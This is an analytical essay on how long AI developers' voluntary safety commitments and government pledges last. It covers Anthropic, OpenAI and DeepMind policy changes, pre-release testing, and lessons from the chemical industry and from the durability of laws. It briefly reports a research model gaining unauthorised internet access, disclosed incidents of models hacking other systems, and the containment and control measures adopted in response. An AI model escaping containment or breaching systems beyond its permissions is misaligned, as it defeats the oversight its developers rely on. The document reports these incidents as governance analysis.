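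If the race is close and even one serious rival is careless, neither condition holds and Anthropic has no duty to wait. A promise to pause would be hardest to keep in that situation. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic argued in the policy's introduction that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful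 models were already available.

Politics had also moved against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

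Anthropic deserves credit for being open about its retreat, which makes the change easier to criticise. Its argument about rivals is also coherent, but it could have made most of that argument in 2023, when it already had competitors and had written a clause about reckless ones. That clause applied only in an emergency and only if there was a clearly bad actor, whereas the 2026 policy relies on ordinary competition and on a situation that Anthropic admitted had "not yet arisen".

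In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Technically it hadn't, because the policy had always been open to amendment. But people had planned around the promise, which the company had advertised. The promise lasted 29 months before a much narrower one replaced it.

#### What the third version added

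The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. Outsiders must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. A further amendment in April 2026 let the trust request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

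METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the first report's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." But Anthropic still controls much of what the public can see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

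Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. One was to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished the method in October 2026.

### A threshold comes into reach

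The most important threshold is now the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. It is also met if models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Gains compound, so if models normally become nine times more capable in a year by some measure, at twice the pace they would become 81 times (9 × 9) more capable.

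In July 2026 Anthropic amended the definition of the threshold so that it would not count AI tools doubling the pace of progress if they only restored an earlier pace. For example, suppose progress used to be a factor of 9 a year and would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI's help. Tools that bring it back to 9 have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress now take one year, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic argued that such a trend might just continue, while the threshold was meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

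METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) pointed out that, in a document from the day before, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerned a single model and the filing concerned the company's rate of progress. Anthropic declared the threshold met even though it had narrowed the definition four months earlier, in July.

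On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will try out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

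*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported that the company might extend the delay in January and was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not react badly to this pause.

Anthropic therefore delayed a model even though, nine months earlier, it had given up its general promise to do so. This supports the company's claim that it would act cautiously without being bound. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage if, as Amodei wrote, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide when the work is good enough. Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built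 safely. The 2023 promise set a lower bar for stopping, because it applied whenever the required safeguards weren't ready, even if the company was confident it would eventually have them.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The framework rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and would keep developing it only if the rating was high or lower.

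In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the capability scale in its *Preparedness Framework* to two levels, "High" and "Critical". Under the framework, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to its ordinary usage rules. The revision followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's head of preparedness as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

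The same revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

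OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in force until a competitor has actually behaved badly. The third version of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors behave well. Often nobody knows what the competitors are doing, and then OpenAI must keep its safeguards but Anthropic doesn't have to delay.

#### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

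OpenAI also changed its practice afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

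These steps extend OpenAI's duties to models still inside the company, for which the 2025 framework required safeguards only at the Critical level. OpenAI acted after an incident, while Anthropic's delay in November did not follow one, but both leading developers gave up time despite close competition. OpenAI can amend the new rules too. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal duties.

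### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological risks, cyber-attacks and AI research. If a model triggered an early warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development or release, or add other protocols to stop it from reaching the critical level without safeguards.

The second version, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. DeepMind also wrote that one company's security measures would be worth much less to society if others did not adopt similar ones. In September 2025, a third version added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

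Most of these changes were additions. But DeepMind wrote much of the framework as aims and recommendations, so it is hard to identify a promise that has ended. The Ford Foundation's charter also lasted because it was vague.

### Promises that ended outright

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that week. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Soon afterwards Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research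 groups, so some of the work continued.

OpenAI's pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If the company's total had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have fallen from 20% of the total to 1.25% by the end of the four years.

OpenAI also disbanded two later teams. Its AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. OpenAI broke it up in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In September 2024, the company had created a Mission Alignment team to promote its mission among staff and the public. It disbanded that team in February 2026, reassigned its members and made its leader "chief futurist".

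Google's pledge on weapons lasted much longer. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

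Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, the same day DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework. Two senior executives wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which rule out much less than the list did.

| Promise or team | Began | Ended | Lasted |
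|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge and Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 months |
| Anthropic's promise to define each safety level in advance | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Anthropic's general promise to pause | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | June 2018 | February 2025 | 80 months |

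These five cases can't give a half-life, because the table leaves out every promise still in force.

### Telling learning from retreat

Companies defend changes to their safety policies by saying that knowledge has improved, and they are partly right. In 2023 Anthropic compared its policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and a company that could never amend such a policy would still be testing today's models with the methods of 2023. But a company can use the same defence whenever it weakens its policy, so it helps to have a way of checking whether the defence is justified.

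Outsiders can usually tell whether a company amended its policy before or after the relevant threshold came into reach, and whether the amendment added or removed duties. While a threshold is distant, nobody knows how burdensome the rule will be, so the company has less temptation to weaken it. A company that is honestly learning from experience should sometimes find that a rule was too weak. If such learning were as likely to tighten rules as to loosen them, the chance that five independent amendments would all loosen them is 1 in 32. An amendment looks most like a retreat when it removes a duty that is about to take effect.

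A small example is Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025, which narrowed its level 3 security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

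The change fails on both timing and direction. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by tricking it than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. This may well be true, but the company could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard, and it cited no new evidence. The damage was limited because the standard still covered theft by outside criminals.

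Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is harder to classify. The timing looks bad, because two weeks earlier the company had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating research. The changes to its duties are mixed, since it removed a duty to stop and added duties to report. Reporting duties can't fully replace a duty to stop, because a report can describe a serious risk without obliging anyone to act on it.

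Anthropic's stated reasons are mixed as well. It learned that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, which is a good reason to rewrite thresholds but not, by itself, to drop the promise to pause. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the safeguards as a precaution. Its points about rivals and politics concern the drawbacks and benefits of keeping the promise, not how dangerous the models are. The rewrite is best described as a weakening of the company's commitment to restraint that also included some real learning about measurement.

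A poor result on this check is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove bad faith. Evidence about a danger tends to arrive when models get close to it, so honest corrections will also tend to come at that point. The check also misses cases where a company reinterprets its policy without changing the text. Zvi Mowshowitz expects developers to alter or sidestep a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't (*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi 2026). He would still like them to honour thresholds in the harmless cases.

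## What becomes of promises that companies make to governments

A company can rewrite its own safety policy without anyone's permission, but if it breaks a promise to a government, someone outside the company can at least object. The leading AI developers have made three large rounds of such promises, none with a penalty for breaking them: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again on 29 September 2026.

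### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises, to President Biden. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

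These promises were fairly easy to make. According to the National Law Review, industry leaders observed that all seven of the first signatories were already doing what they promised. The promises also applied only to future models, which for the September group meant models more powerful than the company's own best one. In *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations."

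Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more signed later. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to define the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below those thresholds.

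The accord of 2026 is shorter, at one page plus signatures. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its text. Each company has to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
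- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026) and names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). It had no dates until 3 December, when a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, agreed some with the companies. They have until 31 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow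 in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Main duties | Test models, share risk information, protect weights, label AI content, report publicly | Publish a framework with risk thresholds, and stop if the risks exceed them | Controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
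| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first; now 31 December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Monitor | None | None | None in the text; a task force now sets dates |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Amazon and Microsoft signed the first two rounds but not the third. Even supporters of the accord disagree about how much it achieves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but wrote that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

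### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the first round in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%.

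| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Nvidia | 50% |
| Anthropic | 80% | Salesforce | 50% |
| Google | 77% | Palantir | 47% |
| Microsoft | 73% | Cohere | 43% |
| Amazon | 67% | Scale AI | 40% |
| Meta | 67% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% each |
| IBM | 53% | Apple | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Inflection is the exception among the July signatories, perhaps because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff eight months after it signed.

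Companies did best on labelling AI content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically, but the eight that do make them still averaged 84%. Public reporting came next at 64%. Red-teaming averaged 35% and rewards for reporting flaws 34%. Protecting model weights came last, at either 17% or 23%. The paper gives both figures, and the gap between them matches the difference between giving Palantir no points and giving it full points. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

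These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, even though it has good reasons for both the security and the secrecy. The scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, when they would have agreed about half the time if each had awarded points at random at the final average rate. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

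The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises, which is harder to determine if they were already doing most of what they promised.

### How well companies kept the Seoul promises

A promise to publish a document by a set date is one of the easiest to check. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a frontier safety policy by the end of 2025. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and finished it in August 2025, about three months later than promised.

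The published policies vary in quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The companies had not agreed to this demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke a promise.

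A dispute over Google shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept its promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. It had called the March release experimental, and the Seoul text doesn't say how soon after a release a company must report.

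It is even harder to tell whether a company has kept the promise to stop, because each company sets its own thresholds. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that it could not commit to the demanding standard on its own. That is difficult to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model at all if its risks exceed the thresholds. But Anthropic could reply that its new policy has new thresholds, and no official body is responsible for deciding whether that reply is good enough. A company can therefore weaken its promise to governments by amending its own policy.

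### Which promises outsiders can check

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework, offered rewards for finding flaws, or labelled its images, but not who has access to the weights or how many people it has assigned to safety. Information sharing falls in between, since the government that receives the information knows about it but the public usually doesn't.

Wang and colleagues gave points only for public evidence, so promises that are hard to see were bound to score badly. The 2023 scores therefore can't support the conclusion that companies keep the promises that people can check. Eight of the sixteen companies also got no points for the promise of a reward programme for reporting flaws, even though such a programme is easy to check because it is useless unless the company advertises it.

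Under the 2026 accord, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a committee. The company chooses the auditor, and outsiders can't see the findings because they go to the board. The companies also promised that their models won't hack into other systems, and if one does, the victim may notice. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

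Someone also has to ask companies what they have done to keep their promises. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, wrote to companies to ask what they had done about the 2023 pledges and a separate accord on elections. Amazon's press office replied that it was still waiting for information because of staff absences, according to emails that the Brennan Center (2025) published. If the pledges had required a yearly report, Amazon would presumably have had one ready.

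### Access to models before release

A safety institute can check much more than the public can if it gets a model early. Under an access agreement, the company lets government testers use a model before its release, sometimes with some of its safeguards removed. The testers spend a few days or weeks looking for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, then report to the company. The company decides whether to change anything and can release the model regardless of what the testers found.

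At the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. Five months later Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute access to their models before release, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Testing before release still became routine. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company by the end of that year.

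The American agreements survived the change of president and the institute's renaming. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Microsoft signed with the British institute on the same day and gave it a broader remit, the newsletter Superintelligence reported.

#### September 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The company had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). It initially limited the model to selected American organisations (Oral, 2026, *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*). By 25 September it had withheld a second model, and OpenAI looked likely to do the same, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic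 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

Press accounts differ on whose decision this was. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic "declined to submit" the model. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, pointed to the White House's request that American officials check new models first. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic may have declined because of that request.

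The order of events is less clear for the first model than for the second. Britain announced on 12 October that its access would continue, and the interruption reportedly lasted 17 days, so it would have begun on 25 September. But Anthropic had withheld the first model from the institute at least 16 days before that. Either the White House made its request earlier than the 17-day figure implies, or Anthropic had some other reason for withholding the model.

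Anthropic probably broke no written promise to Britain under the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to consider evaluations by independent testers, "their home governments", and other bodies those governments think appropriate. Anthropic's home government is the United States government, so Britain still depended on the company's goodwill. Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that testing would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

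### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed. The chemical industry has a much longer record. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry feared strict new laws. In 1988 the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, accidents and safe handling, and required every member to sign up. For years there were no outside audits, and the association did not expel members for breaking the codes.

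Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that large American plants have to report to the government, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. Because the whole industry was getting cleaner, they compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. They found that between 1987 and 1996, members started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly.

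Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a separate study, however, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

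A likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Visibility can't explain it, since emissions were public too. If this carries over to AI, companies will mostly keep promises to protect their model weights, however much they disclose, because they would lose a great deal if someone stole the weights. Promises that mainly protect strangers, such as a promise to delay a profitable model, will be weaker.

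Other programmes have done only slightly better. Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer collected case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan in *Reality Check* (2007) and concluded that voluntary programmes typically improved environmental performance by about 5%. Some programmes' results also included progress made before they began. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, but it measured success from 1988 and so counted three years of earlier reductions. The same mistake is easy to make with the 2023 AI pledges, because a company can score well on them for things it was already doing.

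### Free riding and the threat of law

Industry promises are prone to free riding, in which a company enjoys the benefit of other companies' efforts without making its own. Suppose that keeping a promise costs each of N companies an amount c and produces a benefit B, in public trust for example, that all N share equally. A company gets back only B/N of what its own effort produces, so it gains by breaking the promise whenever

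B/N < c

With six companies, B = 12 and c = 3, each company gets back 2 for every 3 it spends. If all six keep their promises, each ends up with 12 − 3 = 9. A company that quietly breaks its promise while the other five keep theirs ends up with 10, but if all six break their promises for that reason, each ends up with 0.

A threat of law can change this. If breaking the promise raises the chance of a new law by p, and the law would cost the company L, then the company does better to keep its word when

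pL > c − B/N

With L = 20 and six companies, p has to exceed 5%. With sixteen companies, each gets back only 0.75, so p has to exceed about 11%. By this reasoning, the six-company accord should be easier to sustain than the sixteen-company pledge of 2023. But p is close to zero if nobody finds out about the breach, or if politicians have ruled out a law.

There is some evidence that the threat of stricter laws matters. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and where stricter laws were therefore more likely. However, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) found in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* that companies that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors often, and less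 likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Regular inspection may therefore be more useful than a single threat.

For the 2026 accord, the threat of a new federal law is weak. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. But his administration can pressure them in other ways. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this an implicit threat to every developer of frontier models, and argues that the government's review of new models is voluntary in name only. Such pressure can make companies keep a promise to the US government, but it apparently also led them to suspend one to the British government in September.

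Companies can face penalties for breaking a promise even if it is not a government regulation. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026 to test frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The securities industry funds that authority, but brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. Responsible Care had no such powers in the years King and Lenox studied. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body of this kind.

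### The 2023 promises under a new president

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' promises. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, still cited them as building blocks for American policy. Nobody monitored the promises under Biden either, so the change of president mainly removed the administration that had asked for them and had said it would remind companies of their responsibilities.

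In less than three years, one promise became a legal duty and then became voluntary again. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, much as the July signatories had promised to share information about risks. That duty ended when Trump revoked the order. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The details of the review are secret, which has annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

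The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks proved more lasting. Most of the largest developers had published one by early 2025. That September California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The leading companies had already written frameworks, so complying required little change, which probably made the law easier to pass. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. OpenAI has since proposed writing state laws of this kind into federal law, as Khan (2026) explains in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

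California's law fully adopted the promise to publish, but adopted the promise to stop only indirectly. It requires a company to follow its own framework, including any rule about stopping, and the state can punish the company for breaking that rule. But the company can change the framework to remove the rule first, without penalty, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

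## How long laws and executive orders survive

Unlike a company policy, California's law on safety frameworks can't be repealed without winning votes in the legislature. How much this protects the law depends on how often legislatures and voters undo laws they have passed.

In a 2023 paper, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 American state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

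### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Popular policies are more likely to pass and more likely to stay, and many would have become law a few years later anyway, so the number of old laws still in force doesn't show what difference it made to pass them. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. He kept only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote probably had about as much support as one that won 49.5%, and the weather on polling day might have decided either. If narrow winners are in force decades later much more often than narrow losers, the most likely reason is the outcome of the vote.

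A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The gap between the two groups had shrunk from 100 percentage points the day after the vote to about 40. About 20 points of that 60-point drop came from repeals of proposals that had passed. The other 40 came from failed proposals that passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few years or decades.

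Freitas-Groff puts the half-life at about 50 years, but this is the half-life of the gap. The winning policies themselves last far longer. If 80% of them survive a century at a constant hazard, then

h = −ln(0.8) / 100 ≈ 0.22% a year

which is even lower than the closure rate of Kaufman's long-established agencies. The implied half-life is about 310 years, which nobody should take literally. It also describes whether the policy or some version of it is in force, and a legislature can weaken a policy a good deal without ending it.

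### Why so few policies come up again

Freitas-Groff argues that ballot results last because people stop paying attention. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. After that, few politicians see a reason to reopen the matter, whichever way the vote went. Many policies are therefore in place, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want.

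Policies persisted somewhat less if they affected more people directly or if newspapers covered them more before the election campaign. A policy's importance made no clear difference, whether Freitas-Groff rated it on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of its effect on the budget. Results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, so forgotten, obsolete laws don't explain it.

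Coate and Morris offer a rival explanation in *Policy Persistence*. They argue that people who benefit from a policy adapt to it, which makes them willing to pay more to keep it. A farmer who buys machinery for a subsidised crop will fight harder for the subsidy than before the purchase. Freitas-Groff looked for signs that policies create their own support over time and found none. That is evidence against the theory as a general account of state referendums, though it could still be right about subsidies.

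Freitas-Groff's results concern close votes, and readers asked whether they also apply to policies with wide support. He replied that the pattern looked similar in states where a referendum needs a supermajority, although the data there were noisy. In a simulation, the effect of passage after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, because those tend to pass eventually anyway. He added that getting a policy onto the ballot and passed, when nobody else is pursuing it, has perhaps a 50% larger effect than tipping a vote already under way.

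Local proposals to buy land for conservation can return to the ballot soon after they fail. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applies the same method to 1,640 referendums in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Within five years, places where a proposal had narrowly failed held on average 0.47 more votes on the subject than places where one had narrowly passed, and they approved 0.28 more proposals. About half of second attempts succeeded.

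These results are mostly compatible with Freitas-Groff's. If more than a quarter of the municipalities that narrowly lose a vote win one within five years, and few of the rest ever try again, the share with the policy in force will level off at around his 40%. Still, land funding in municipalities where the vote first failed never caught up, on average, with funding in those where it passed. Land votes are also unusual because they typically pay for a purchase. A later council can stop buying farms, but the ones the town already owns remain protected unless somebody decides to sell them.

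### What Congress changes and what it repeals

Federal laws face the same neglect, but well-organised parties and interest groups watch them more closely. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. A speaker for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarised their findings: in each of its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance of changing or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending. About 15% ended within 20 years. Programs that survived their first decade or so were much more likely to continue unaltered.

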